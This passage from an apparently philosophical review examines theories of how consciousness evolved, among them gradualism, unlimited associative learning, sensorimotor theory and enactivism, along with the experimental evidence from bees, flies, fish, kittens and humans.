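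On this view, the physical details matter because a different kind of control system would do different things. Jékely has proposed that ordinary nervous systems were preceded by a "chemical brain", in which cells released many kinds of signalling molecule that any cell with the right receptor could pick up. Godfrey-Smith expects such a brain would have been slow, with less coherent large-scale rhythms. He also thinks ordinary computers lack the relevant dynamics whatever program they run, though engineers might be able to build an artificial system that has them.

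Birch doubts that the rhythms help explain experience. The philosopher David Chalmers asked in the 1990s why oscillations in the brain should give rise to experience, and Birch thinks the question is just as hard when the oscillations are global. The worm *C. elegans* is a further difficulty because it also has brain-wide patterns, which help regulate its behaviour and sleep. Either the worm feels, or such patterns aren't enough for feeling and something else is needed. A gradualist can call the worm a borderline case, but can't check this from the patterns. The philosopher Ned Block asked why electric lights, which flicker at many frequencies and might be expected to disturb the brain's rhythms, have no obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith wrote that this was a "good question" but didn't answer it.

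Godfrey-Smith presents much of his account as a "how possibly" story, which describes a way experience could have arisen without establishing that it arose that way. He finds it hard not to regard the animals that appear at the end of the story as experiencing beings, but adds that such intuitions don't count for much. People tend to see anything active as animate, so an account full of spontaneously active brains may make the mind-body problem feel easier without solving it.

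### A cluster without a scale

The features in this account do not always occur together. In 2017 Godfrey-Smith compared how well animals sense the world with how well they learn from the good and bad consequences of their actions. Spiders behave in complex ways and many depend on sophisticated senses, but he knew of no clear demonstration that they learn this way. Some slugs and snails do learn this way, though their eyes are simpler. He warned that it is hard to prove an animal lacks an ability, but if the contrast holds up, neither animal is closer than the other to human experience. Biological complexity also has no overall order from least to most, because one organism may have a more complicated life cycle and another a more complicated body.

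Godfrey-Smith compares experience with life to make this easier to accept. A biologist who knows that a virus has genes but no metabolism of its own can still ask where viruses came from, but gains little by asking whether they are really alive. Biologists kept "alive" as a loose word without discovering a hidden fact that settled the matter. Godfrey-Smith expects the study of experience to go the same way. For some animals, a full answer to whether they have experience would describe which experience-related features they have and how those features fit together.

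Viruses show that a category can look all-or-nothing without being so, but experience may be different. Few people think that someone who knew everything a virus does would have anything left to discover about whether it is alive, whereas many think that a complete description of a worm's behaviour and neurons would leave open whether it feels anything. Godfrey-Smith attributes much of this conviction to language, including metaphors such as "lights on", and to unreliable intuitions about cases so unlike our own.

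### Did experience come late?

In *Other Minds*, Godfrey-Smith held that features that evolved late transformed an older kind of experience. He contrasted this with the "latecomer" view that there was no experience until those features evolved. Latecomer theorists have in mind sophisticated abilities, such as working memory or a global workspace, that perhaps only mammals and birds have.

Their best evidence is unconscious vision. The neuroscientists David Milner and Melvyn Goodale studied D.F., a woman whose brain damage left her unable to report how a slot was tilted, but who could still turn a card to the right angle and post it through. They attributed this to the dorsal stream, a brain pathway that uses vision to guide movement. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that such unconscious vision also has a point of view, in the sense that it takes in only part of the world from one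 position. If he is right, a point of view could have evolved through all of Godfrey-Smith's stages without any animal feeling anything.

Godfrey-Smith replies in part by warning against inferring too much from such cases. Block imagined "super-duper-blindsight", in which a person sees normally and uses this vision freely, but doesn't experience it as vision. Godfrey-Smith argues that to support the latecomer view, the experiments would have to show that something like this is possible for every sense and for thought, all at once. Real blindsight is much more limited, and people have to be prompted to use it. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, who have written on the ancient origins of consciousness, argue that a fish with only such abilities couldn't detect danger well enough to survive. These points undermine the inference from the experiments to the latecomer view, but they don't establish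 that an animal doing everything at once must feel something.

His other reply is that late features may shape experience without creating it. People see normal colour at the edges of their visual field, even though colour processing is poor there, so the brain must be filling some of it in. A creature unable to do this might still have visual experience, but of a different kind. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) also rejects the idea that only vertebrates have the right kind of brain for experience. Complex behaviour evolved separately in several groups of animals with very different bodies and brains.

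*Metazoa* suggests that processing which stays in the background in people might be part of other animals' experience. Birch considers this a fair speculation but doesn't know what evidence could support it. Biologists normally assume that a function such as digestion works in animals much as it does in people until they learn otherwise, and a sceptic can argue that they should assume the same about unconscious vision. This argument relies on blindsight being unconscious. The philosopher Ian Phillips regards it as degraded conscious vision, but Birch judged in 2021 that most researchers disagreed with him.

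The philosopher Lakhany (2025), in *Evolution & Experience*, defends the latecomer view by asking what experience does for an animal. A global workspace is clearly useful for planning and for working through a problem in steps. Simpler animals seem to manage without one, so Lakhany sees no need to attribute experience to them. In *Other Minds*, Godfrey-Smith had cited an experiment on zebrafish. After an injection thought to cause pain, the fish moved to a tank they normally disliked if it contained a painkiller. Lakhany replies that a fish could keep swimming until the drug dulled its damage receptors, without feeling anything.

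Lakhany also tests the conditions he finds in the book, which include a loop between sensing and acting, some memory, and a distinction between self and other. Rats that have lost all the brain above the midbrain still struggle against a feeding tube, push at it with their forepaws and cry out. He thinks these rats meet the conditions and probably feel nothing. But they still have their midbrain, where Merker locates the core of consciousness, so the example will persuade only those who already think experience needs the forebrain.

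Godfrey-Smith had already rejected the demand that experience have a separate function. He argues that once evolution has built something that acts as animals do, it has built something that acts from a point of view, and experience needs no further function. This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can't look for a behaviour that experience makes possible beyond what the animal's sensing and acting already explain.

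Lakhany, like Godfrey-Smith, denies that a late start had to be abrupt. He suggests that experience could have grown gradually with working memory and information sharing, as if on a dimmer switch. But he defines a state as either experiential or not, and his examples, such as being drugged or short of sleep, are all definite experiences. His account therefore explains how experience became richer, but still implies that it began abruptly. To avoid this, a latecomer theorist would have to accept borderline cases of experience, as Godfrey-Smith does.

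The disagreement over timing seems hard to settle. De Weerd and Dung (2025) challenge the idea that evolutionary considerations can supply independent evidence about consciousness. Birch proposes taking several markers of conscious processing in humans, such as the ability to learn across a gap in time, and checking whether they appear and disappear together in other species. He expects this to provide evidence of experience in octopuses and some arthropods, which would count against the latecomer view. It might not help settle whether consciousness began gradually, because a cluster of markers could have a sharp or a blurred boundary.

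## Learning and choice as the origin of consciousness

Godfrey-Smith traces experience to how animals act from moment to moment, but an older proposal starts from how they learn. In 1883 the biologist George John Romanes, a follower of Darwin, argued that an animal has a mind if it learns to make new adjustments, or to modify old ones, from its own experience. His reason, in a passage reprinted in Tufts University's *Animal Cognition* (2001), was that a reflex is inherited machinery, and heredity can't have provided in advance for changes to it during one animal's life.

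Romanes, who used "mind" to mean consciousness, was a gradualist. Ginsburg and Jablonka write in *The origin of consciousness* that he thought most animals were conscious, and that those with the simplest learning had the simplest consciousness.

His reason looks weak now, because an organism can inherit a general mechanism for learning and use it to cope with things none of its ancestors met. Machines can learn too, such as Ginsburg and Jablonka's example of MuZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go, shogi and 57 Atari games, and which they consider no more conscious than a washing machine. People also learn some things without awareness. In a 2020 review, *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, Birch cites experiments in which people acquired fear responses to stimuli they had not consciously seen. As with the Mimosa plant, the question is which kind of learning matters.

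### A method from the study of life

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka looked for that kind with a method they took from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who worked on the origin of life. Gánti saw that although biologists disagree about what life is, they largely agree on a list of capacities that are together sufficient for it. A living thing maintains a boundary, has a metabolism, stays stable, stores information, regulates its interior, grows, reproduces and eventually dies. Gánti then designed a minimal chemical system with these capacities, the "chemoton", which couples a metabolism, a membrane and a store of information.

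He also wanted a single capacity that would reveal the presence of all the others. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce lineages that vary in open-ended ways, as organisms with DNA do. Viruses have this ability without being clearly alive, but they need living hosts, so a world containing only viruses is impossible. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call such a capacity a transition marker, meaning that its presence shows that the transition, here to life, has already taken place.

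In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) list eight features that they think most researchers would accept as together sufficient for minimal consciousness. They use unlimited associative learning as their marker. Birch and colleagues argue that a living thing could not learn in this way without all eight features.

| Feature | What the animal does | Why open-ended learning needs it |
|---|---|---|
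| Global access | Shares information among perception, memory, evaluation and action | To combine what different senses pick up |
| Unity and differentiation | Perceives a blue box, but can still tell its colour from its shape | To learn about compounds of several features |
| Selective attention | Makes some stimuli stand out and ignores others | To pick a compound out from its background |
| Intentionality | Represents the world and its own body | To store links between the things it represents |
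| Integration over time | Holds on to information after a stimulus ends | To build chains of associations |
| Flexible evaluation | Treats the same thing as good or bad in different conditions | To learn from reward and harm |
| Agency and embodiment | Controls what its body does | To select actions and learn about them |
| Self-other distinction | Separates the effects of its own movements from outside events | To learn what its actions cause |

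Associative learning is the formation of an if-then link, either between two stimuli, such as a buzzer and food, or between an action and its outcome, such as pressing a lever and getting food. To count as unlimited, it has to include four abilities:

- The animal can learn about new stimuli made up of several features, and tell them apart from similar ones.
- It can give the same stimulus or action a different value when conditions change.
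- It can learn across a gap between a stimulus and its consequence, which psychologists call trace conditioning.
- It can use what it has learned as the basis for learning something else. In second-order conditioning, for example, a stimulus becomes attractive or frightening only because it predicts another one that the animal has already learned about.

"Unlimited" means that there are far more possibilities than an animal could encounter in its lifetime. An animal that can detect 30 features, each present or absent, faces more than a billion combinations. At one new combination per minute, it would need about 2,000 years to encounter them all.

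### A bird meets a new insect

Suppose a young bird eats plain flies that buzz and striped beetles that don't, and both are good food. Then it meets an insect that is striped and buzzes. The bird swallows it, and ten seconds later its throat begins to burn.

No single feature of the insect predicts the burning. If the bird values buzzing at +1 and stripes at +1 and adds them, the new insect scores +2 and looks like the best meal yet. If it made both values negative, it would stop eating flies and beetles. The bird needs to give the combination its own value, say −5. Jablonka and Ginsburg think this is beyond animals with only limited associative learning, which links simple stimuli and actions.

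The insect has gone by the time the burning starts, so the bird has to keep a trace of it for ten seconds and attribute the burning to the insect rather than to the leaf now in front of it. The bird also has to allow for its own movements, since the buzzing grew louder partly because the bird was flying towards the insect.

The bird later notices that these insects gather on one bush, and it avoids the bush even though the bush has never hurt it. Then it moves to a wood where the striped, buzzing insects are harmless. It gets hungry enough to try one, and nothing bad happens. The insects' value of −5 now has to become positive, while the values of flies and beetles stay the same. If a hawk starts hunting near the insects, the bird has to reverse its behaviour again.

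Jablonka and Ginsburg propose an architecture that could do all this. Separate units handle sensing, movement, memory and value, each with several levels of processing. Two-way connections link them to a central association unit, which resembles a global workspace. In the example, the sensory unit combines the stripes and the buzz, the memory unit stores the encounter, the value unit marks it as bad, and the motor unit prepares to approach or avoid. The central unit combines their results and sends signals back to all of them. Jablonka and Ginsburg suggest that in early vertebrates the memory unit also served as the central unit.

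### A transition with a grey zone

Jablonka and Ginsburg describe consciousness as a new "mode of being". They think that before unlimited associative learning evolved, a falling tree in the forest made no sound, because no creature could consciously hear it. Birch and colleagues likewise begin by saying that there is a line somewhere in nature between systems with no experience and systems with some. These claims suggest that consciousness began suddenly.

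However, they end the same article by calling the boundaries between modes of being "vague". They point out that it isn't clear whether a chemoton without a self-copying molecule would be alive, and they expect similar borderline cases for consciousness. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) compare two pictures of the transition, a light bulb that is either on or off and a dimmer switch. They find the light bulb unconvincing for life and suspect it is wrong for consciousness too.

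The half-built chemoton is a better comparison than the dimmer because it is a real borderline case. The dimmer fits a sharp beginning followed by brightening, as it does when Lakhany uses the same image. However, Ginsburg, Jablonka and Birch offer the chemoton as an analogy and don't argue in detail that experience can be borderline.

Their case for gradual assembly is stronger. Unlimited associative learning evolved from limited associative learning, which came after still simpler forms such as habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated harmless stimulus. The abilities that make up unlimited associative learning may also have evolved at different times. Birch and colleagues predict that a species with one of these abilities will probably have the others, but they allow for exceptions. The pond snail *Lymnaea* may be an exception. It shows second-order conditioning with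 simple tastes, but they know of no tests of whether it can discriminate among compound stimuli. Even if the abilities evolved gradually, there may have been a decisive last step, as with James's balance.

Calling the origin of consciousness a "transition" leaves open whether it was gradual or sudden. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) argues that a transition should change what can evolve afterwards, and such a change could take millions of years. The marker leaves the question open too. Animals without it may also be conscious, so it shows only that consciousness began no later than a certain time.

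According to the theory, learning about the world drove the evolution of the brain architecture that supports consciousness, but in a living animal the activity of that architecture is enough for experience. Jablonka and Ginsburg therefore think newborn babies can feel hunger before they show unlimited learning. Similarly, they think a person feels the knee-jerk reflex when its signals reach a brain with this architecture, but the leg can kick without any feeling if an injury has cut the spinal cord off from the brain.

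### Tests on people

If the theory is right, people should be unable to do this kind of learning with stimuli they don't consciously perceive. Most of the evidence concerns the time gap. In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and then blew a puff of air at one eye, while a film distracted them. In one version, the tone was still sounding when the puff came, and people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they noticed that it predicted the puff. In the other, a silence of half a second to one second separated the tone from the puff, and only people who noticed the relationship learned to blink in time. Patients with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, learned normally without the gap but failed to learn with it.

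Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, describes a 2000 follow-up by Manns, Clark and Squire, who asked some people to predict the air puff and others to predict their own blinks. Only those predicting the puff learned across the gap, presumably because thinking about blinks distracted the others from the link between tone and puff.

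These experiments provide limited evidence about whether learning across a gap requires experience of the stimulus. The people who failed to learn presumably experienced both the tone and the puff but did not know that one predicted the other. To test the role of experience, researchers need stimuli that people process without experiencing.

A 2012 study of sleeping people provides a partial test. Anat Arzi and colleagues played them tones, each followed after a gap by a pleasant or unpleasant smell, a procedure called trace conditioning. People sniff more strongly at pleasant smells, even when asleep. The sleepers came to sniff differently at the tones alone, and still did so after waking, without knowing they had learned anything. Gottlieb treats this as evidence against a link between trace conditioning and awareness. The evidence isn't decisive, because sleepers may have experiences they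 later forget, and the task involved only one of the four abilities.

Birch and colleagues cite evidence from studies of waking people that a person must be conscious of a cue to learn which action to take in response, or to adjust quickly when the cue's meaning reverses. They call the evidence inconclusive but mostly supportive of the theory. In 2021, they knew of no one who had used all the abilities together unconsciously.

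They propose harder tests using backward masking, in which an experimenter hides a picture from awareness by flashing another immediately after it. People should be unable to learn about the hidden picture if it is a new compound or if its consequence follows after a delay, though they may still manage simpler learning. People with blindsight should show the same pattern in the blind part of their visual field. A failure to learn would need careful interpretation, because masking and brain damage also weaken the signal reaching the learning system.

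### Bees, flies, fish and cuttlefish

In 2018 Breno Mansur and colleagues gave honeybees a problem much like the bird's. They harnessed the bees and rewarded them with sugar after a light alone or a smell alone, but not when the two came together. The bees learned to respond less to the combination than to either part. If they had added up the values of light and smell, they would have responded most to the combination. Other experiments have found second-order conditioning with smells in bees and fruit flies.

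It is harder to prove that insects can learn across a gap. Most experiments have used smells, and Birch and colleagues note that some of the smell may linger until the reward or punishment arrives. Dhruv Grover and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by training fruit flies with visual patterns in a virtual-reality arena. The flies learned across the gap, and certain neurons in the centre of the brain stayed active during it. Distractions disrupted that activity, much as they interfere with trace conditioning in people.

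Goldfish can discriminate among new compound stimuli, form second-order associations and learn across a gap in time, which is called trace conditioning. Trace conditioning depends on the hippocampus in mammals and on the corresponding part of the brain in goldfish. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues taught six cuttlefish which of two visual cues led to food and then swapped the cues. The animals learned the reversal, and those that learned faster were also better at waiting for food they preferred. They waited between 50 and 130 seconds, but this wasn't trace conditioning because they could see the food the whole time.

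The main weakness of these results is that they come from separate experiments. When Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2020, nobody had directly tested whether any animal could learn a second-order association between new compounds across a time gap. A bee might use one mechanism to learn about visual patterns and another to learn about sequences of smells, with no central unit that does both.

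Jablonka and Ginsburg nevertheless conclude that the full ability exists in all the vertebrates that researchers have tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, cuttlefish and squid. Fossil brains suggest that the necessary structures appeared in vertebrates and arthropods during the Cambrian period, roughly 540 to 485 million years ago. Octopuses and their relatives came about 250 million years later. On this account, consciousness arose independently two or three times, and some lineages probably lost it when their brains shrank or disappeared.

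### Would passing the tests show experience?

Many theorists would doubt that an animal is conscious even if it passed every test. Gottlieb argues that trace conditioning clearly counts as evidence of consciousness on only a few theories, which would make the marker less neutral than it appears. Higher-order theorists, who hold that a state is conscious only if the creature represents itself as being in that state, reject the marker outright. Humphrey also rejects it, because he thinks unlimited associative learning shows intelligent access to information without felt experience.

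Carruthers and the philosopher Christopher Masciari make a subtler objection. People have all eight features in an elaborate form, and nobody knows how much simpler each could be before experience disappears. Birch and colleagues reply that people can lose language, or have no mental imagery, and remain conscious. They argue that removing everything that seems dispensable in this way leaves the minimal architecture. The reply works well for language, since people who have lost and regained it can describe what that was like. It is less secure for other abilities, such as understanding other minds, as Birch and colleagues acknowledge. It also doesn't show that experience survives the loss of all these abilities at once.

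Others think the theory requires too much. Godfrey-Smith argues that it exaggerates the importance of learning, because an animal that moves fast through a changing scene has to bind, integrate and attend to what it is sensing whether or not it learns anything. Birch and colleagues accept that real-time action may have mattered more than learning in driving the Cambrian explosion, when animals diversified rapidly. They still regard learning as the better marker, because researchers can test for it even in animals without sophisticated distance vision. This is a good reason to use learning as evidence of experience, but it doesn't support the claim that experience came from learning.

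Jablonka and Ginsburg's 2025 article gives choice a larger role through "mental selection", in which conscious animals shape the evolution of others by what they notice and prefer. The male peacock spider raises brightly coloured flaps, waves his legs and vibrates in front of a female, who may eat him if the display fails to excite her. Such displays could evolve only if females can compare complex patterns and value some above others. Flowers that depend on bees have colours and scents that flowers relying only on wind lack.

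These examples are good evidence that animals can discriminate, but weaker evidence that they feel. A machine that removed the insects that least resembled leaves would favour better camouflage just as a hungry bird does. The case for mental selection assumes that unlimited associative learning brings experience with it, so using mental selection to prove that assumption would be circular.

### Feelings as a common currency

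The philosopher Walter Veit also dates consciousness to the Cambrian, but he thinks it began with feelings of good and bad. In *The Origins of Consciousness or the War of the Five Dimensions*, Veit (2022) quotes Romanes's view that even the dimmest consciousness must include "the capacity of preferring some of its states to others". He argues that sensory detail, a sense of self, and the unity of experience, both at a moment and over time, are not the core of consciousness, and that at least the two kinds of unity came later. He also rejects the idea that consciousness is all-or-nothing.

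Veit's explanation is the pathological complexity thesis, in which "pathological complexity" means the difficulty of the trade-offs an animal faces in trying to survive and reproduce. For example, an animal that finds an unguarded nest has to weigh its hunger against the risk that the parents will return. Food and danger have no common unit, but the animal can compare them if each feels good or bad to some degree. It then does whatever feels best overall. As Cambrian animals gained more flexible bodies and more possible actions, these trade-offs became much harder, and it became worthwhile to have feeling as a common scale for comparing options.

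Veit's proposal gives feeling a clear function and requires less of an animal than unlimited associative learning does. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that this sort of evaluation needs the whole architecture of unlimited associative learning, because an animal has to represent its options before it can compare them. Veit also has to explain why the common currency used to compare options should be conscious, since a thermostat with several sensors could put all its readings on one scale without feeling anything.

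Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, give less weight to any single function. They describe three levels of biological organisation: life, which appeared at least 3.7 billion years ago; simple nervous systems, about 580 million years ago; and consciousness, 560 to 520 million years ago, in animals with a set of "special neurobiological features". These features include image-forming eyes, brain maps of the body and its surroundings, many layers of processing with two-way connections, attention, memory, and the coding of things as good or bad. They tentatively suggest that a conscious brain needs more than 100,000 neurons.

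Like Morgan, they call consciousness emergent, but they think ordinary interactions among the parts of a complex system can explain it. They attribute consciousness to vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, nearly the same groups as Jablonka and Ginsburg do. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not independent confirmation, because both lists of features include attention, memory, evaluation and the integration of the senses.

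Feinberg (2025), in *Neurobiological emergentism*, calls animals at the middle level "presentient", a term that suggests borderline experience, but the earlier article labels the same level "not conscious". Animals at this level have nervous systems of intermediate complexity, which does not necessarily mean that their experience is intermediate too.

### Can evolutionary history be evidence?

All three accounts include a plausible story about the Cambrian, but De Weerd and Dung (2025) argue in *How to Live in the Moment* that evolutionary history can't be the primary evidence for a theory of consciousness. If a theory implies that consciousness began at a certain date, its defenders can't cite that date as support unless they can establish it some other way. Fossils alone don't establish it. A fossil may show that a part of the brain grew, but researchers need to know what that part does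 for consciousness before they can draw any conclusion about experience.

De Weerd and Dung take Veit as their main example. They grant that Cambrian animals needed a common currency for their decisions. This would explain why animals evolved a way to evaluate things as good or bad, but not why the evaluations are felt. Veit replies that felt evaluation is easier or more efficient than the unconscious kind, but de Weerd and Dung find no evidence for this in the evolutionary record. They also point out that rival stories are easy to invent. Humphrey, for example, proposes that consciousness evolved because understanding one's own mind helps one predict what others will do. On his account consciousness would also be useful, but self-awareness would be central instead of pleasure and pain.

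They suggest that researchers could get better evidence by identifying a brain mechanism that handles trade-offs and checking whether it behaves differently when people perceive something consciously rather than unconsciously. Evolutionary history would still be useful afterwards. If two distantly related animals were conscious and their common ancestor was not, a function that consciousness served in both would be a good candidate for what it does in general.

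In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, Veit calls this criticism a straw man. Biologists use research on human eyes to explain how the eye evolved, and nobody says their explanations are therefore not evolutionary. Veit has never proposed ignoring experiments on people. He wants to supplement them with evidence about ancestral ways of life, particularly because human evidence becomes less reliable for animals that are less like us.

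This is a fair defence of using both kinds of evidence, but the comparison with eyes is imperfect. Biologists can check whether an animal's eye forms an image without settling any dispute about what seeing is, but they have no comparable check for whether an animal's evaluations are felt. De Weerd and Dung emphasise this point. Veit leaves his answer on conscious and unconscious evaluation to a separate article.

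De Weerd and Dung exempt Ginsburg and Jablonka from their criticism because the case for unlimited associative learning rests on theories of consciousness and research with living animals. The Cambrian date follows from that case, so it is only as secure as the link between learning and awareness in people. Finding more fossil brains would not strengthen that link.

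## Perception as skilled interaction with the world

The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë think perception is itself a skill, whereas theories that trace consciousness to learning usually treat it as something an animal already has when it starts to learn. In *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), they argue that seeing is a way of exploring the world and consists in using practical knowledge of how sensory input changes with movement. They use the term "sensorimotor contingencies" for the lawful relations between movement and sensory input.

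They ask readers to imagine engineers steering a remote-controlled submarine around the wreck of the *Titanic* after a sea monster has scrambled its cables. The screens and dials no longer make sense. By pressing each button and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which display belongs to a camera and which lever moves a robot arm. The brain has a similar problem, because nerve impulses from the eye are much like nerve impulses from the skin. On this theory, vision differs from touch in how the signals change when the person moves.

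### Seeing and touching the same edge

Suppose someone looks at the straight edge of a long table and then, with their eyes still open, puts a finger on it.

| What the person does | The edge they see | The edge they touch |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the eye or finger along the edge | Almost nothing changes | Almost nothing changes, apart from some rubbing |
| Moves the eye or finger off the edge | The image shifts, curves, and loses detail and colour | The contact slides across the skin and stops |
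| Leans closer | The image grows | Nothing changes |
| Closes their eyes | The edge disappears | Nothing changes |
| Presses harder | Nothing changes | The pressure increases |

Moving along the edge has the same effect in sight and touch because the edge is straight. As the eye moves along a straight line, the line keeps stimulating the same receptors as long as its ends stay out of view. O'Regan and Noë point out that this would be true even if the optic nerve were wired at random, so a brain could detect straightness without knowing in advance what its signals meant. The differences between the two columns make one experience visual and the other tactile.

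In von Holst and Mittelstaedt's model, the brain subtracts self-caused changes to reveal a stable world. O'Regan and Noë instead think that seeing a table as stationary is knowing that its image would shift one way if the eye moved left and the other way if it moved right. They also cite measurements showing that the brain's signal for eye position can start to change 200 milliseconds before the eye moves and becomes accurate only about a second after the eye stops. That is far too slow to line up snapshots from eyes that move several times a second. The argument works well against an internal panorama, but it doesn't rule out other uses of an efference copy, such as the one Heisenberg and Wolf found in fruit flies.

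An obvious objection is that people can see without moving their eyes. They can pick out a target from a series of pictures shown for an eighth of a second each, too short for an eye movement. O'Regan and Noë reply that people can recognise familiar things from a few features. In 1990 Tatjana Nazir and O'Regan asked people to learn three unfamiliar symbols that vanished whenever their eyes moved. The learners needed hundreds of trials, and often failed to recognise a symbol that appeared half a degree to one side, about the width of the full moon. But they must have seen something on the early trials, so the experiment shows that eye movements help people learn shapes, not that seeing requires them. This is compatible with the theory, which requires people to be using their knowledge of what movements *would* do. They can use that knowledge while keeping still.

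### Why experiences differ, and why there are any

In *Neural dominance, neural deference, and sensorimotor dynamics* (2007), the philosopher Susan Hurley distinguished two problems. One is why activity in some part of the brain produces an experience of red rather than green, or of seeing rather than hearing. The other is why that activity produces any experience at all.

Sensorimotor theory was designed mainly for the problem of differences. O'Regan and Noë compare seeing red with driving a Porsche. The feeling of driving a Porsche consists in how the car accelerates and corners, together with the driver's confident knowledge of how it will respond, rather than in any single sensation. Similarly, seeing red consists in knowing how the input would change if the eye moved over the surface or the light varied. They conclude that seeing red has no further inner quality, so there is no need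 to explain how the brain produces one. The theory explains well why seeing differs from touching. It is less convincing for colours, because it seems possible for two people to have mastered the same laws while one sees red where the other sees green. O'Regan and Noë deliberately leave that puzzle aside.

Mastering the laws can't be enough for experience. A guided missile has mastered some of them, since its steering takes into account that the target's image will shift right when the missile turns left. D.F., the patient who could post a card through a slot but couldn't report the slot's tilt, had a much more impressive skill. O'Regan and Noë therefore add that a creature is visually aware of something only if it also uses its mastery in thought and planning. On this view, a distracted driver like Armstrong's becomes aware that the car ahead is red only by thinking about the colour, mentioning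 it or using it to make a decision.

This condition, which concerns what happens inside the creature, provides most of the explanation for why there is any experience. It resembles the information sharing in global workspace theory. *Workspace and sensorimotor theories* (2009) proposes combining the two approaches, using workspace theories to explain how there can be consciousness at all and sensorimotor theories to explain its character.

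O'Regan has tried several ways of filling the gap. In *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of "corporality" and "alerting capacity"*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) ask why sensing has a feel and thinking does not. Corporality means that sensory input changes when the body moves. Alerting capacity means that a sudden change in the input grabs attention, whereas nothing alerts a person to having forgotten a Latin noun overnight. These properties distinguish seeing from remembering, but an engineer could build both properties into a robot. By 2014, in *The explanatory status of the sensorimotor approach to phenomenal consciousness*, O'Regan had accepted that being conscious of something also requires a cognitive mechanism like the one in higher-order theories.

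Whether this answer allows for degrees depends on the version. In 2001 O'Regan and Noë called visual awareness "a matter of degree". For example, someone waiting at a traffic light may realise that it will make them late without noticing that it is red. Only a few of a scene's countless features influence a person's thoughts and words at any moment. People can therefore be aware of more or less of a scene, but being aware of one feature could still be sharply different from being aware of none. O'Regan's later work goes further, giving the self a larger role and describing consciousness as a patchwork with no simple line between creatures that have it and creatures that don't. This is close to Godfrey-Smith's cluster of features, but O'Regan's features are more intellectual, so fewer animals would have many of them.

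### The living body in enactivism

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch took a broader view of action in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), the book that introduced enactivism. They argued that an organism's history of acting helps determine which features of its surroundings matter to it, and so what its world is like. They denied that the mind's job is to build an internal copy of a ready-made world.

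Thompson developed the biological side of this idea in *Mind in Life* (2007). A living cell maintains itself. Its chemical reactions build a membrane, which keeps the chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. Because the cell has to maintain itself, some things are good for it and others are bad. Sugar molecules would exist without bacteria, but they are food only for something that needs them. A bacterium that swims towards sugar treats it as worth having, which Thompson calls sense-making. A missile does not make sense of its target in this way, and hitting the target destroys the missile.

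Thompson concluded that life and mind are continuous: the organisation that makes something alive is a simple version of the organisation that makes a mind, and nervous systems elaborate it. In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson (2005) therefore argues that O'Regan and his collaborators, in their sensorimotor theory, pay too little attention to the self that has the experience and to the awareness people have of their own bodies before they reflect on them. He replaces the usual mind-body problem with a "body-body problem", which is how the body a person feels from the inside relates to the organism that biologists study. Thompson presents this as a way of recasting the explanatory gap. It makes the two sides of the gap seem less alien to each other, but it doesn't explain why an organism that maintains itself should feel anything.

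Enactivists disagree about whether every organism feels something. The philosopher Hans Jonas, a major influence on them, thought all life has at least an infinitesimal degree of awareness. Noë, in *Out of Our Heads* (2009), held that recognising a bacterium as an agent with needs already means recognising the beginnings of a mind, though those beginnings need not include experience. In *Mind in Life*, Thompson doubted that single cells have experience and thought it probably requires a nervous system. In 2022 he took the idea that all life is sentient more seriously but did not endorse it.

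Jonas's view still implies a sharp beginning because, as James argued, even an infinitesimal awareness is some awareness. Sense-making may be a better candidate for something that comes by degrees. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-maintenance alone is all-or-nothing, because a cell either keeps itself going or falls apart. He argued that for things to go better or worse for an organism, it must also detect that it is approaching its limits and act to avoid them. Organisms can do this to very different extents. But if experience also needs a nervous system, the gradual growth of sense-making doesn't show that experience began gradually.

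Enactivism also combines an account of how a body maintains itself with an account of how an animal perceives by dealing with its surroundings. A person could accept either account without the other. For example, someone who thinks experience depends on metabolism could still deny that it depends on acting in the world. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) puts theories that base consciousness on the organism at a different level from theories that base it on the organism together with its environment.

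### Three claims about action

Defenders of both theories cite experiments on movement and perception. These experiments could support any of three claims:

- Action shapes what people and animals perceive.
- Perception cannot develop without action.
- Action is part of what experience is.

The claim that perception needs action to develop differs from the claim that action is part of experience. Learning to play the piano requires practice, for example, but practice isn't part of a performance in the way that moving the fingers is. A brain-threshold theorist can agree that action shapes perception and that perception needs action to develop, since action could do both by changing the brain. Only the claim that action is part of experience conflicts with a purely brain-based theory.

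Stewart (2022), in *The evolution and development of consciousness*, argues that conscious processing first arose because it helped animals coordinate their bodies with their surroundings in real time, as in hand-eye coordination. This could be true even if the brain now produces experience without relying on action.

There is good evidence that action shapes perception. In 2003 Mark Wexler showed people ambiguous patterns of visual motion. The motion reaching the eye was the same in each case, but what people saw depended on whether they moved their own heads, pushed themselves along in a wheelchair, or were moved by an experimenter. So the details of the command to move affected perception.

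### Active and passive kittens

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known evidence that perception needs action to develop. They raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from three hours a day in a lit, striped carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around, and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so that both had nearly the same view. Held and Hein then put them on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens showed no sign of telling the sides apart. The passive kittens recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light.

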